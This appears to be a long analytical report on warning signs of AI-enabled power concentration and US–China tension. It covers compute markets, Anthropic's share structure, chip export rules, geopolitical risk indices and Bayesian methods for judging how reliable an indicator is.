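Rental prices are available much sooner than estimates of use, but they help to detect only overbuilding. So far they are evidence against it. Epoch AI reported in May that the hourly price of renting an AI chip had risen by about 30% in 2026. In the third quarter, Anthropic spent $5 billion on computing power at short notice, at much higher prices than in its long-term contracts. *Hyperscalers Stack*, published by Second Order by TKN, reports that Amazon's cloud business says it has sold out into 2028, though Amazon has a commercial interest in saying so.

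The evidence on use leans towards concentration. Epoch AI works through an example in which two developers start with 20% of the world's running compute, close to what OpenAI and Anthropic had at the end of 2025, and quadruple their compute each year while the world's total triples. After five years their share would be:

20% × (4/3)⁵ ≈ 84%

This is an illustration rather than a forecast, and Google or Meta could grow as fast. The developers may also run out of money first. If Anthropic's revenue stopped growing, it could not pay for what it has ordered, and its suppliers would be left with idle data centres. Today's apparent concentration would then have been overbuilding. If the richest companies bought the unwanted data centres cheaply, concentration could increase further.

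### How developers can compete while depending on the same suppliers

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, tracks which AI models are on the "AI economic frontier", meaning that no other model offers the same quality for less. The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence markets* finds that models typically stay there for only a few months. The number of developers reaching this frontier rose from two to eight in three years, and the price of AI models, adjusted for quality, fell by nearly 80% between January 2024 and April 2026.

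That is good evidence of competition for ordinary customers but weaker evidence about the most capable models, because a cheap model of middling quality can also be on the price-performance frontier. Eight developers could take turns offering the best value even if only two could build the most powerful system.

The OECD also finds that the overwhelming majority of leading models come from the United States or China, and that a few companies supply the inputs everyone else needs. In 2023, Nvidia had about 90% of the market for graphics processors, the main type of AI chip. A rival model can overtake a leading one within months, and many customers can switch by changing a few lines of code. But designing a competitive chip or building many data centres takes years and a great deal of money, so few companies try.

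Competition among developers can strengthen their suppliers, because every developer that wants to catch up needs more chips. Ten equal developers that all rented from one cloud company would have a low HHI, yet that company could cut off any of them. Model prices would give little warning, because they could keep falling until then. The OECD is particularly concerned about companies that both rent out computing power and sell their own AI models, because they can favour their own products. Exclusive contracts, or suppliers making rival developers wait longer than their own, would be better warning signs than model prices.

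### Rivals that own and supply each other

Google owns part of Anthropic, which is both its competitor and its customer. Anthropic has committed about $121 billion to Google's cloud business. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic also pays SpaceX up to $15 billion a year for the Colossus 1 data center and part of a second site, more than it spent on all its compute in 2025.

Alphabet owns part of SpaceX too. Its stakes in companies including SpaceX and Anthropic brought it a gain of $99 billion in the second quarter of 2026 and a loss of nearly $9 billion in the third, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *投资亏损86亿美元，谷歌母公司第三季度净利润下降25%* (2026). This swing of about $108 billion came from changes in share values, not from anything Google had built, so it could mislead anyone who uses Alphabet's profits to measure its strength in AI.

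Such links also make it easy to count the same money more than once. Amazon has committed up to $33 billion to Anthropic, according to Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*, and Anthropic is a large customer of Amazon's cloud business. Some of the money may therefore appear as investment in Anthropic, then as Anthropic's spending, and then as Amazon's revenue.

The effect of these stakes on competition is less clear. If Google owned 10% of Anthropic, taking $1 billion of profit from it would cost Google $100 million as a shareholder. That would give Google a little less reason to cut Anthropic off, but also less reason to compete hard with it. Treating their market shares as separate therefore overstates how independent the two companies are.

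### Who decides at Anthropic?

Owning part of a company doesn't always bring a say in how it is run. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October, describes five kinds of share:

| Share | Holder | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| Class T (one share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the board |
| Class F (one share) | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% on most other matters, including the remaining directors |
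| Class A | The public, the founders and other investors | One vote per share, but never more than 49.9% in total |
| Class N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires them |
| Class E | Employees other than the founders | Only on a few specified matters |

Anthropic's trust is meant to be independent, and its trustees have no financial interest in the company. Four of its five seats are filled. As Popular AI (2026) points out in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, the trust and the founders' company can together elect every director. So 11 people choose the whole board, and a change in Anthropic's market share would not alter that.

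Even fewer people can decide most other shareholder votes. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, explains that a majority of the founders directs the Class F share's votes, so four of the seven are enough. If they can't form a majority, its votes follow those of the Class A shareholders. The share disappears after fewer than three founders have been left at the company for 90 days. If only three remained, two of them could control 50.1% of the vote.

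The founders' financial stake is much smaller than their voting power. Each owns about 240 million Class A shares. Based on the share count in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Sets a $70 to $78 Price Range* (2026), adjusted for the final size of the sale, the seven together own about 13% of a company worth around $1.1 trillion. They have pledged to give away 80% of their holdings, which would leave them with less than 3% of the company but 50.1% of the vote. A concentration index based on share ownership would have fallen after the November sale, even though the sale added many new owners and no one to the group that decides.

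The trust has no authority over daily management or strategy, and a chief executive who wanted to misuse the company's AI systems could instruct them without a shareholder vote. Mowshowitz also concludes from the filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. If so, the trust is a weaker check on the founders than its power over the board suggests. The arrangement does make it very hard for a hostile buyer or investors who want quicker profits to take over the company.

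Special voting shares are too common to be much of a warning in themselves. Lichtenberg reports that 41% of companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of share. A change to the arrangement would be more informative, such as an amendment that weakened the trust, long-vacant trustee seats, or founders leaving until only three remained. As a listed company, Anthropic now has to disclose charter changes, so outsiders would probably learn of a formal change within days.

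## Which government actions signal rising tension?

Unlike a company that misleads investors in its prospectus, a government that misleads its rivals can't be sued. To judge whether tension is rising, outsiders therefore need to consider what each government would lose by saying or doing things it didn't mean.

### Why costly actions reveal more than speeches

Leaders can make threatening speeches whether they intend to fight or are bluffing, so a speech does little to show which. An action reveals more if a bluffer would be unwilling to take it. *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon, 1997) describes two kinds of costly signal. Leaders sink costs by spending money in advance, for example to mobilise troops. They tie their hands by making a public commitment that would hurt them at home if they broke it.

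Suppose mobilising costs 4 units and breaking a public commitment also costs 4. The price of each signal then depends on what happens next:

| Signal | Rival gives way | Rival resists and the leader backs down | Rival resists and the leader follows through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sinking costs | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Tying hands | 0 | 4 | 0 |

In Fearon's model, leaders do better on average by tying their hands, and they lose nothing when it works. But tying their hands also makes war more likely, because it gives them a reason not to back down if a rival resists. Leaders in the model never bluff with either signal, though Fearon acknowledged that this doesn't seem to hold in every real case.

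Slantchev (2005) argues in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises* that mobilising both sinks costs and ties hands, because it costs money whatever happens but also improves the chance of winning a war. In his model, bluffing becomes possible. Export controls similarly cost a country's own companies sales while slowing the rival down. A government might impose them purely to slow the rival, without meaning to send a message.

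Governments can sometimes also learn from statements that put neither money nor public reputation at stake. Trager's *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy* describes one such case, in which Germany privately conveyed its position to Russia in noncommittal language. Outsiders rarely hear such messages, so two governments may understand each other much better than their public behaviour suggests.

Promises of restraint are especially hard to trust. Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would punish a leader for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, particularly if the United States gained from it. A fine that looks enormous today could also become trivial to a country that AI had made vastly richer.

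Most government actions on AI are more serious than a speech but less serious than a mobilisation. The costs below are rough judgements, and each action can have a cause other than rising tension.

| Action | Cost to the government | Another possible reason for it |
|---|---|---|
| Speech | Almost none | Pleasing voters, or bargaining |
| National strategy | Little until money follows | Routine planning |
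| New task force or agency | Some staff and money | Rivalry between departments |
| Limits on researchers' travel | Lost contacts and knowledge | A recent spying case |
| Export controls | Lost sales and possible retaliation | Lobbying by domestic companies |
| Pressure on a company, or a takeover | Lawsuits and perhaps a lost supplier | A contract dispute |
| Military protection of data centres | Forces that it can't use elsewhere | Terrorism, or a war nearby |
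| Agreement with a rival | Depends on inspections and penalties | Good publicity |

Governments pay for some commitments over time. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, gives the example of a government that commits to keep accounting for the AI chips in its data centres. Each year of payment makes the commitment more believable, so a programme still funded in its third budget is better evidence than its announcement.

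### Trump's statements and the November chip rule

President Donald Trump's statements about AI risk changed repeatedly in autumn 2026. On 14 September he called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported. Later that month he and China's leader, Xi Jinping, agreed to set up a channel for discussing AI safety, according to CBS News. On 4 October he announced a task force called the "Super Intelligence Force", the Washington Examiner reported. In early November Reuters quoted him as saying "I don't mind guardrails", provided they didn't leave the United States far behind China. On 19 November he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg.

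On the day of that last remark, a US rule took effect that could deprive Chinese AI developers of much of their computing power. Exporters now need a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre in the world that they know will provide "significant" compute to companies headquartered in China or certain other countries, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's guide, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it handles. An H100 chip has about 15,800 units, so the threshold is equivalent to roughly 760 H100s.

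That threshold is very low. The estimates given earlier imply that Chinese companies were renting about a million H100e abroad at the end of 2025, more than a third of all the compute they could use. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the threshold must get a licence by 17 February 2027 or "face future export restrictions". The rule also requires licences for shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, though it exempts qualifying American companies there.

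By Fearon's standard, the rule is much stronger evidence than any of the speeches, because it will probably reduce American companies' sales and it risked Chinese retaliation just before Trump met Xi. It shows that the US government will accept some losses to limit Chinese AI. It is weaker evidence that the government wanted a confrontation, because the government had strong domestic reasons to act.

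ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026) reports that Jensen Huang had resigned as Nvidia's chief executive the week before. Huang had come under scrutiny for his ties to a Chinese executive who used to lead Megaspeed, a Singapore company that American authorities suspect of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had complained that the Commerce Department was slow to restrict sales to Megaspeed. The Commerce Department's export control bureau, BIS (2026), announced the rule but said, unusually, that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written it. The rule may therefore reflect a dispute within Washington as much as relations with Beijing.

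Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick may have held back the earlier restrictions to avoid a "blow up" with China. If officials delay controls when relations are good, a few quiet months could mean that they are waiting for a better moment to impose new restrictions.

Counting new rules would also be misleading. The November rule formally removed most of the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, including its controls on exporting model weights, but this changed little in practice because the Trump administration had already said in May 2025 that it wouldn't enforce the rule. Analysts would get a better indicator by estimating how much compute each change gives or takes away, then tracking licences and penalties to see whether officials enforce it, with February's deadline as an early test.

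### How each government sees the other's measures

American and Chinese officials described the November rule very differently. BIS said the rule would stop companies from getting around "existing restrictions". In Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026), a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson accused the United States of abusing export controls and suppressing China's high-tech industries. China's commerce ministry said the rule departed from a consensus between the two leaders, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026).

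If Chinese officials believe what they said, they think Washington broke an understanding, while American officials think they were only enforcing an old policy. The Chinese interpretation matters more for predicting China's response, even if the American one is legally correct. Morrison Foerster calls some of the rule's legal claims about the status of earlier data centres contestable.

China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if the United States "insists on going its own way", but it named no measure or date, so China could drop the threat with little consequence. Two days later Xi welcomed Trump to Shenzhen. The Chinese account of the meeting, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), described relations as generally stable and positive.

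In October 2025 China announced that foreign companies would need its permission to export many products containing even small amounts of Chinese rare earths, metals used in magnets, weapons and chipmaking equipment. The rule put Chinese sales at risk and gave customers a reason to look for other suppliers. China suspended it for a year after Trump and Xi met later that month. A severe restriction can therefore be a bargaining move, and its withdrawal may be weak evidence about the longer rivalry.

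Travel limits on AI researchers are a less visible signal. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that Chinese authorities had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid visiting the United States. The advice could be meant to protect secrets or to keep the researchers from being arrested, but both motives imply that officials see individual scientists as strategic assets. Outsiders might first notice such limits when several researchers cancel conference talks.

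Each side may also mistake companies' behaviour for government policy. Patell and Guest cite research on how Chinese military researchers responded to AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind system that surpassed human players at Go. The military researchers consistently linked DeepMind's abilities to American state power, although DeepMind was part of a private company. Many Americans likewise link Chinese companies to the Chinese state, with more reason. China's policy of military-civil fusion speeds the flow of technology from companies to its armed forces, and Segal writes that the Communist Party is clearly in command, even though companies' interests don't always match the state's.

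Semafor's *AI is driving geopolitical instability, officials warn* (2026) reported in July that the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI had asked Washington to restrict the use of powerful new Chinese models in the United States. Both companies would gain commercially from losing a cheap competitor, but officials in Beijing could still take the request as a sign of future American policy.

### Pressure on AI companies

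The dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of War shows how far a government may go to influence an AI developer. Segal writes that the two fell out in late 2025 and early 2026 over the use of AI for surveillance and autonomous weapons. The department designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, apparently to punish it and intimidate other technology companies. At the time, Anthropic's Claude model was supporting American military operations in Iran.

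Because the Pentagon has kept using Claude, the designation looks more like an attempt to stop a supplier from setting conditions than a response to unsafe software. This matters for coup risk because a developer that can refuse certain military uses is one of the few outside checks on how an army uses AI. But a supplier that can veto military operations also has power nobody elected it to hold, so the dispute doesn't show that the government was wrong to object.

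The Pentagon dispute and the June order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 both moved decisions from Anthropic to the state, which is the change to record when watching for concentration. In the dispute, officials objected to Anthropic's limits on the use of its models, and in the order they imposed limits of their own. An index of how strictly the government regulates AI might treat these as opposite changes.

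The same action can mean different things in different countries. A Chinese government order to an AI company would be less surprising than an American one, because the Communist Party routinely directs private companies towards its goals. A Chinese developer openly refusing such an order might be more informative. In the United States, the clearest warning signs would be the government taking voting shares in a developer, placing officials in charge of its research, or forcing several developers to merge.

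### Threats to data centres

A data centre is easy to find and hard to move, so it can become a target in wartime. *AI Sovereignty* (Clancy and Naugle, 2026) compares data centres to airfields, which house a country's air power in places an enemy can locate and attack. Clancy and Naugle considered many of these risks hypothetical when they began their work in January 2026, but by the time they finished, Iran had targeted data centres with drones.

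Iran has also threatened the Stargate data centre in the United Arab Emirates, a project involving OpenAI. Threats are easy to make, but this one is more believable because Iran has already sent drones against similar buildings. The threat also shows that a country can become a target by hosting another country's computers.

The drone attacks on data centres are weaker evidence that competition over AI causes wars. Iran was already fighting the United States, so the attacks gave no early warning of the war, and a data centre is a valuable target whether or not the attacker cares about AI. A similar attack between countries at peace would be far more alarming, because it would fit the theory that states will use sabotage to stop a rival from overtaking them in AI.

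Clancy and Naugle's model suggests watching more than the AI sites themselves, since a rival could also slow a country's AI development by attacking its electricity, water or chip supply, or by drawing away its skilled workers. Hackers probing the substation that powers a large AI site would be an earlier sign than drones flying over it, though the site's owner or a spy agency would probably detect the probing first and might not disclose it.

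Defences are harder to interpret. Air defences around a data centre could mean that the government expects an attack, but they could also reduce the danger by making an attack less tempting. An observer would learn more from the timing, for example if several governments installed them within a few months with no war nearby.

### Signs of easing

An observer who recorded only hostile acts would see tension rise every year, so signs of easing need equal attention. Autumn 2026 provided several:

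- On 9 November six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. According to The Next Web, it promises outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but sets no deadlines. Neither the United States nor China signed.
- On 19 November Trump and Xi agreed to draw up an action plan for what China calls a relationship of "strategic stability". BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), from a news aggregator, says they also agreed to establish minimum guardrails for AI.
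- Also on 19 November, Trump, Xi and Russia's Vladimir Putin held their first three-way talks, on subjects including nuclear arms. Associated Press' *Trump, Xi and Putin hold first-ever three-way talks, discussing nuclear arms* (2026) allowed that the meeting might prove to be "a quickly forgotten photo op".
- On 23 November the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, called for countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight, Al Jazeera reported.

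These steps require very little of the participants. Agreeing to write a plan is easier than carrying one out, and the Secretary-General can propose a framework but can't make the great powers accept it. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes the two leaders holding hands and briefly hugging while their disputes over AI chips remained unresolved. The next day, CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reported analysts' warnings that the new chip restrictions and an unfinished tariff deal would test the improvement in relations.

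The safety channel could be the most useful of these steps, even though it demanded little of either government. After the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, the United States and the Soviet Union set up a direct line between their capitals to help avoid misunderstandings. The agreement to create a channel is weak evidence of better relations, but a working channel could prevent a mistake whatever the two governments think of each other. Signs that it works would include named officials on each side and regular test calls, which outsiders might learn about, and its use after a real incident.

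Such channels matter more when decisions are made faster. According to Semafor, leading Chinese researchers have warned that AI is speeding up decisions and leaving less room for diplomacy.

### Counting tension in newspapers

Judging government actions one by one leaves a lot of room for opinion. The Geopolitical Risk (GPR) Index from *Measuring Geopolitical Risk* (Caldara and Iacoviello, 2022) replaces some of that judgement with a count of articles about wars, terrorism and international tension in ten American, British and Canadian newspapers. The index is the share of each month's articles that are on these topics, scaled so that the average from 1985 to 2019 is 100. If the share is normally 3% and rises to 6% one month, the index for that month is 200.

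An article matches if it contains certain pairs of words, such as "war" or "conflict" within two words of a word like "fear", "risk" or "crisis". Five of the eight categories cover threats, and the other three cover acts such as invasions and terrorist attacks. The search leaves out articles containing words like "movie", "anniversary" or "sport", because these articles often use the language of war for something else.

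These rules fit AI competition poorly. "Embargo" and "sanctions" count only if the article also contains a military word such as "troops" or "weapons", and "export controls" isn't on the list. The rules could therefore miss a long report on chip restrictions. An article mentioning "trade war fears" would count as a threat of war, because the list excludes "price war" but not "trade war".

Caldara and Iacoviello checked the index in several ways:

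| Comparison | Correlation with the index |
|---|---|
| People's judgements of more than 7,000 articles | 0.93 |
| Headlines on 44,000 *New York Times* front pages | 0.86 |
| Worldwide deaths from conflict | 0.82 |

The first two results show that the index tracks what newspapers report, as it was designed to do. The third is less impressive than it looks because the two world wars dominate both series, and the relationship weakens after the 1950s. The correlation with deaths is also much lower for threats (0.46) than for acts (0.83).

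None of these checks shows that the index gives advance warning, and its record before major wars is mixed. Its threats component rose sharply in September 1938, during the crisis over Czechoslovakia, almost a year before the Second World War began. But newspapers seem not to have anticipated the First World War, and the index spiked during the Cuban Missile Crisis, which did not lead to war. In American data since 1985, an unexpected rise in reported threats led to only a small, brief rise in reported acts. An unexpected rise in acts led to a sharp rise in threats, which suggests that much of the threat reporting follows events.

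The index can also rank dangers badly. It reached 228 in October 1962, when the Cuban crisis could have led to nuclear war, but 290 in September 2001. Caldara and Iacoviello note that the Cuban crisis was probably far more dangerous than people understood at the time. They also warn that the index may miss changes that unfold over many years, such as the fall of communism. It could also miss a steady shift in AI capability.

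### What language models add

*The AI-GPR Index* (Iacoviello and Tong, 2026) replaces the word pairs with a language model. After a broad keyword search, GPT-4o-mini scored about 4.6 million articles from three American newspapers for geopolitical risk on a scale of 0 to 1, using each article's headline and opening. This cost about $450.

Their error figures show that the older keyword search flags 33 of every 1,000 typical articles, and about 26 of those discuss geopolitical risk. It misses about 25 others, or roughly half of the relevant articles. Carlson and Dell (2025), in *A Unifying Framework for Robust and Efficient Inference with Unstructured Data*, also found that the keyword index substantially underestimates risk compared with human readers. These misses would distort the trend little if their share stayed constant, but that share might change as the language of conflict changes.

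When Iacoviello and Tong compared the model's scores with a human reader's, about 13% of the articles it flagged were false alarms, compared with 21% for the keyword method. All of the model's false alarms had low scores. The disadvantage is that nobody can fully explain why a language model gave an article 0.4 and not 0.2, whereas anyone can inspect a list of keywords.

The *AI-GPR Index* (2026) may be especially useful for monitoring AI rivalry because its website separates the initiator of each event from the country responding to it, and sanctions from military conflict. An observer could follow American measures against China separately from Chinese measures against the United States. However, the published figures ended in March 2026, while Caldara and Iacoviello update their daily keyword index every week.

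Both indices are based on English-language newspapers. Ioannou, Prioriello and Durrani point out in *Measuring geoeconomic tension* that the GPR Index for France measures how British and North American journalists view risks involving France. Their own index uses language models to analyze sixteen French, German, Italian and Spanish newspapers. It separates military and political tension from the use of economic pressure for political ends, and has a separate series for disputes over technology. A chip restriction that the original index misses should appear in that series.

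An index based on newspaper articles can't detect what journalists don't know, such as secret sabotage or a private ultimatum. Adding Chinese newspapers would be of limited help because the government controls what they publish. If they suddenly published more hostile articles, that would be closer to an official speech than to an independent measurement. It could still be worth investigating, since a government may want to prepare its public before doing something that would cause them hardship.

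## How can the reliability of a warning signal be measured?

A burst of hostile articles in Chinese newspapers or a jump in chip purchases is a useful warning only if it is more common before trouble than at other times. For events that happen often, an observer can check this by counting past cases. No AI-driven coup or war has happened yet, so the examples below use invented numbers to explain the method. The section then discusses which parts of the method still apply when there are no past cases to count.

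### Counting hits and false alarms

Suppose an observer has records for 1,000 country-years, where one country watched for one year counts as one. A coup followed in 20 of them. The observer compares these with the years in which some indicator passed its threshold:

| | Coup followed | No coup followed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal | 16 | 98 | 114 |
| No signal | 4 | 882 | 886 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

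The detection rate is the share of events that the signal flagged beforehand, here 16 ÷ 20 = 80%. The false alarm rate is the share of years without an event in which the signal fired, here 98 ÷ 980 = 10%. The base rate is the share of all years in which the event happened, whether or not the signal fired, here 20 ÷ 1,000 = 2%.

Only 16 of the 114 signals came before a coup, so the chance of a coup after a signal is about 14%. The signal appeared before four-fifths of the coups and in only a tenth of the uneventful years, but uneventful years outnumber coup years by 49 to 1, so most signals are false alarms.

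Flood forecasters also use a false alarm ratio, which *Socio-meteorology* (2021) defines as the share of warnings that turn out to be wrong. For this indicator, 98 of 114 warnings are wrong, so the ratio is 86%. A seller could truthfully quote the indicator's 10% false alarm rate, and a buyer who saw only that figure could wrongly expect most warnings to be right.

Overall accuracy is even more misleading. The indicator was right in 898 of the 1,000 years, but an observer who never warned would have been right in 980. *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot* (Saito and Rehmsmeier, 2015) gives an example of a test with the same detection rate, false alarm rate and accuracy in two groups. The test's positive results are right 60% of the time in the group where half the cases are actually positive, and 33% of the time in the group where a quarter are.

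### How early is early enough?

The table also depends on how long the observer waits for a coup after a signal. If six of the 16 successful signals came too late for anyone to respond, the useful detection rate is 10 ÷ 20 = 50%. *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises* (2018), which re-examines Pearl Harbor, counts such late alerts as misses.

Almost any signal looks reliable if the observer waits long enough for a crisis. The Pearl Harbor model assumes that a crisis will come eventually, so an alert can be premature but never false. To avoid this problem, an observer must fix the waiting period before looking at the results. Drehmann and Juselius (2012), in *Improving EWIs for banking crises*, accept signals between one and five years ahead, because banks need about a year to build up reserves and a warning that comes too early can lose political support while the boom continues.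 They also want signals to persist, because officials usually watch a trend for some time before acting on it.

An indicator's reliability can depend on how far ahead it is used to predict an event. In banking, *Evaluating early warning indicators of banking crises* (2013) found that one measure worked best several years before a crisis and another worked best shortly before. For AI, the right lead time depends on how long the response takes. A government may be able to arrange an audit in weeks, while a new law could take years.

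### Moving the threshold

A lower threshold catches more real events but also causes more false alarms. Suppose the indicator's readings follow a bell curve in uneventful years and a second bell curve, centred about 2.1 standard deviations higher, in the years before coups. Moving the threshold then gives these results:

| Threshold | False alarm rate | Detection rate | Chance of a coup after a signal |
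|---|---|---|---|
| Very strict | 1% | 42% | 46% |
| Strict | 5% | 68% | 22% |
| Middle | 10% | 80% | 14% |
| Loose | 20% | 90% | 8% |
| Very loose | 30% | 95% | 6% |

A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots an indicator's detection rate against its false alarm rate for every possible threshold. A useless indicator gives a diagonal line, because it fires equally often whether or not a coup is coming. The better the indicator, the more its curve bulges towards the top left corner, where it would detect every coup without a false alarm.

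The area under the curve summarises this in one number, from 0.5 for a useless indicator to 1 for a perfect one. It is also the chance that a randomly chosen year before a coup has a higher reading than a randomly chosen uneventful year. Here the area is high, at about 0.93, but it doesn't depend on the base rate, so it doesn't measure how many warnings will be false. For rare events, Saito and Rehmsmeier recommend plotting the share of warnings that are correct against the detection rate.

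### From a signal to a probability

Bayes' rule gives the same 14% without a table of 1,000 years. The probability of an event after a signal is:

P(event | signal) = P(signal | event) × P(event) ÷ P(signal)

The vertical bar means "given". The probability of no event after a signal has the same form:

P(no event | signal) = P(signal | no event) × P(no event) ÷ P(signal)

Dividing the first line by the second cancels P(signal) and leaves:

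odds after the signal = odds before the signal × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the signal is if the event is coming than if it is not. For a signal that fires, it is the detection rate divided by the false alarm rate. In the example:

- Odds before the signal: 2 to 98, or 1 to 49
- Likelihood ratio: 80% ÷ 10% = 8
- Odds after the signal: 8 to 49
- Probability after the signal: 8 ÷ (8 + 49) ≈ 14%

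The absence of a warning also changes the estimated risk. The indicator gives no warning before 20% of coups and in 90% of years without a coup, so a year with no warning has a likelihood ratio of 0.22 (20% divided by 90%), which lowers the chance of a coup from 2% to about 0.45%.

Dramatic evidence can have a likelihood ratio close to 1. Schweitzer's *Bayesian Analysis for Intelligence* describes how CIA analysts used Bayes' rule in the 1970s to estimate the chance of war in the Middle East. In one worked example, Israel's finance minister describes the economy as one of "war and scarcity". An analyst thinks there is a 99% chance of hearing this if Israel is planning an attack and an 80% chance if it isn't. The likelihood ratio is 1.24, so the remark raises the probability of an attack from 10% to 12%.

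### When several indicators are really one

If a second indicator of the same quality also fires, and is independent of the first, it multiplies the odds by 8 again, to 64 to 49, which is a probability of about 57%. Independence here means that, once we know whether a coup is coming, the second indicator is equally likely to fire whether or not the first did.

If the second indicator repeats the first, it always fires when the first does, so its likelihood ratio is 1 and the probability stays at 14%. Most pairs of indicators fall in between. Suppose the second fires after 90% of the first one's correct warnings and 50% of its false alarms. Its likelihood ratio is then 0.9 ÷ 0.5 = 1.8, and the two signals together raise the probability to 23%.

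Compute estimates, company spending and data centre counts overlap because a single chip purchase can affect all three. When Microsoft buys a large batch of Nvidia chips, the purchase adds to Microsoft's capital spending and to the Nvidia revenue that Epoch AI uses to estimate chip sales. It may also lead to new cooling units that appear in satellite images. Epoch's methods link the three measures further, because it uses spending to check who owns the chips and recent purchases to guess which chips a data centre holds.

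An ordinary investment boom could set off all three of these signals. An observer who treated them as independent, each with a likelihood ratio of 8, would raise their estimate of the probability of the feared event from 2% to 91%. If the three were really one signal, the estimate should rise only to 14%.

Overlapping sources are still useful for checking measurements. Satellite images can confirm that a company installed the chips it bought, but they add no evidence that the build-up will end in a seizure of power. That evidence has to come from things that can change while chip purchases stay the same, such as who can vote on how a developer is run, or whether a cloud company stops supplying its rivals.

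In a 1969 experiment on the chance of war between the Soviet Union and China, the CIA dealt with overlap by hand, merging several analysts' lists of events into one list of roughly independent events. Fisk's *The Sino-Soviet Border Dispute* gives a hypothetical example in which one analyst lists a Soviet diplomatic probe and another lists a contact between American and Soviet officials. Both are the same event, so the merged list would include it only once. When Schweitzer's participants saw two items as overlapping, they rated only one.

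Earlier evidence can also make a new signal less informative. Jack Zlotnick, in *Bayes' Theorem for Intelligence Analysis*, imagines a large country that threatens a small neighbour and then moves troops to the border. By then, the threats have convinced analysts that the large country will at least apply heavy pressure. Troop movements are almost as likely if it is only applying pressure as if it plans to invade, so their likelihood ratio is close to 1. If it does invade, the movements will look like an obvious warning in hindsight.

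### How costs set the threshold

Whether a 14% chance justifies a response depends on what a mistake would cost. Let F be the cost of responding when nothing was going to happen. Let M be the extra loss from failing to respond when the event was coming, compared with responding in time. If the probability of the event is p, responding is worthwhile when:

p × M > (1 − p) × F, which means p > F ÷ (F + M)

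Suppose, using invented figures, that a miss does 100 units of harm. An unnecessary outside audit might do 0.5 units, suspending a model unnecessarily for several months might do 5, and an unnecessary nationwide halt to AI training might do 50. The audit is then worthwhile if the probability that the danger is real exceeds 0.5%, the suspension if it exceeds 4.8%, and the halt if it exceeds 33%. One signal from the earlier example would justify the audit or the suspension, but the halt would need two independent signals.

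The same costs determine where to set the indicator's threshold. For each response, this table adds up the losses from misses and false alarms over the 1,000 country-years:

| Threshold | Audit | Suspension | Nationwide halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very strict | 1,165 | 1,209 | **1,650** |
| Strict | 665 | **885** | 3,090 |
| Middle | 449 | 890 | 5,300 |
| Loose | 298 | 1,180 | 10,000 |
| Very loose | **247** | 1,570 | 14,800 |
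| Never respond | 2,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Always respond | 490 | 4,900 | 49,000 |

The cheapest response works best with the loosest threshold, even though about 94% of the warnings at that threshold are false, while the nationwide halt needs the strictest. Using a single threshold for every response would be wasteful because one that suited one response would suit another badly.

The last two rows show what the observer could achieve without an indicator. *Toward robust early-warning models* (2015) measures an indicator's usefulness as its improvement over the better of those two options, divided by the improvement a perfect indicator would make. For the suspension, that is (2,000 − 885) ÷ 2,000, or 56%. For the halt it is only about 18%, so even a very good indicator helps little in deciding whether to take a very costly step.

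Without an indicator, someone who can order cheap audits should order one every year, because the 2% base rate is above the 0.5% threshold at which an audit becomes worthwhile. An indicator is then mainly useful for showing when an audit is unnecessary. *From trends to optimized forecasts* (2026), on warnings of sudden climate shifts, points out that a response that costs nothing needs no warning. It also counts lost credibility among the harms of false alarms. Hundreds of unnecessary audits might make people ignore the next warning, so the harm from a false alarm could grow with each one.

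Scientists often accept a result only if it would arise by chance less than 5% of the time. *Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions* (2012) argues that this habit is dangerous in early warning because it treats a false alarm as worse than a missed catastrophe. The costs of the two errors are also poorly known. Drehmann and Juselius cite an earlier simulation by Drehmann, in which plausible costs of banking crises and regulation could justify caring almost entirely about misses or almost entirely about false alarms. They therefore compared indicators by the area under the ROC curve, which doesn't require choosing the costs, though an official who sets a threshold still has to choose them.

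### When the event has never happened

No AI-driven coup has occurred, so the first column of the two-by-two table is empty and the detection rate is undefined (0 ÷ 0). Observers can still measure false alarms. If a signal fired in three of the last 20 quarters, none of which had a coup, its false alarm rate is about 15% so far. But a low false alarm rate doesn't show that a signal works, because a broken indicator that never fires would have a rate of zero.

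A few years without an AI-driven coup are also weak evidence about the base rate. If the chance of a coup had been 50% a year since ChatGPT's release in late 2022, there would still have been about a 6% chance (0.5⁴) of getting through four years without one. A rate that high is implausible for other reasons, but the short record alone barely rules it out.

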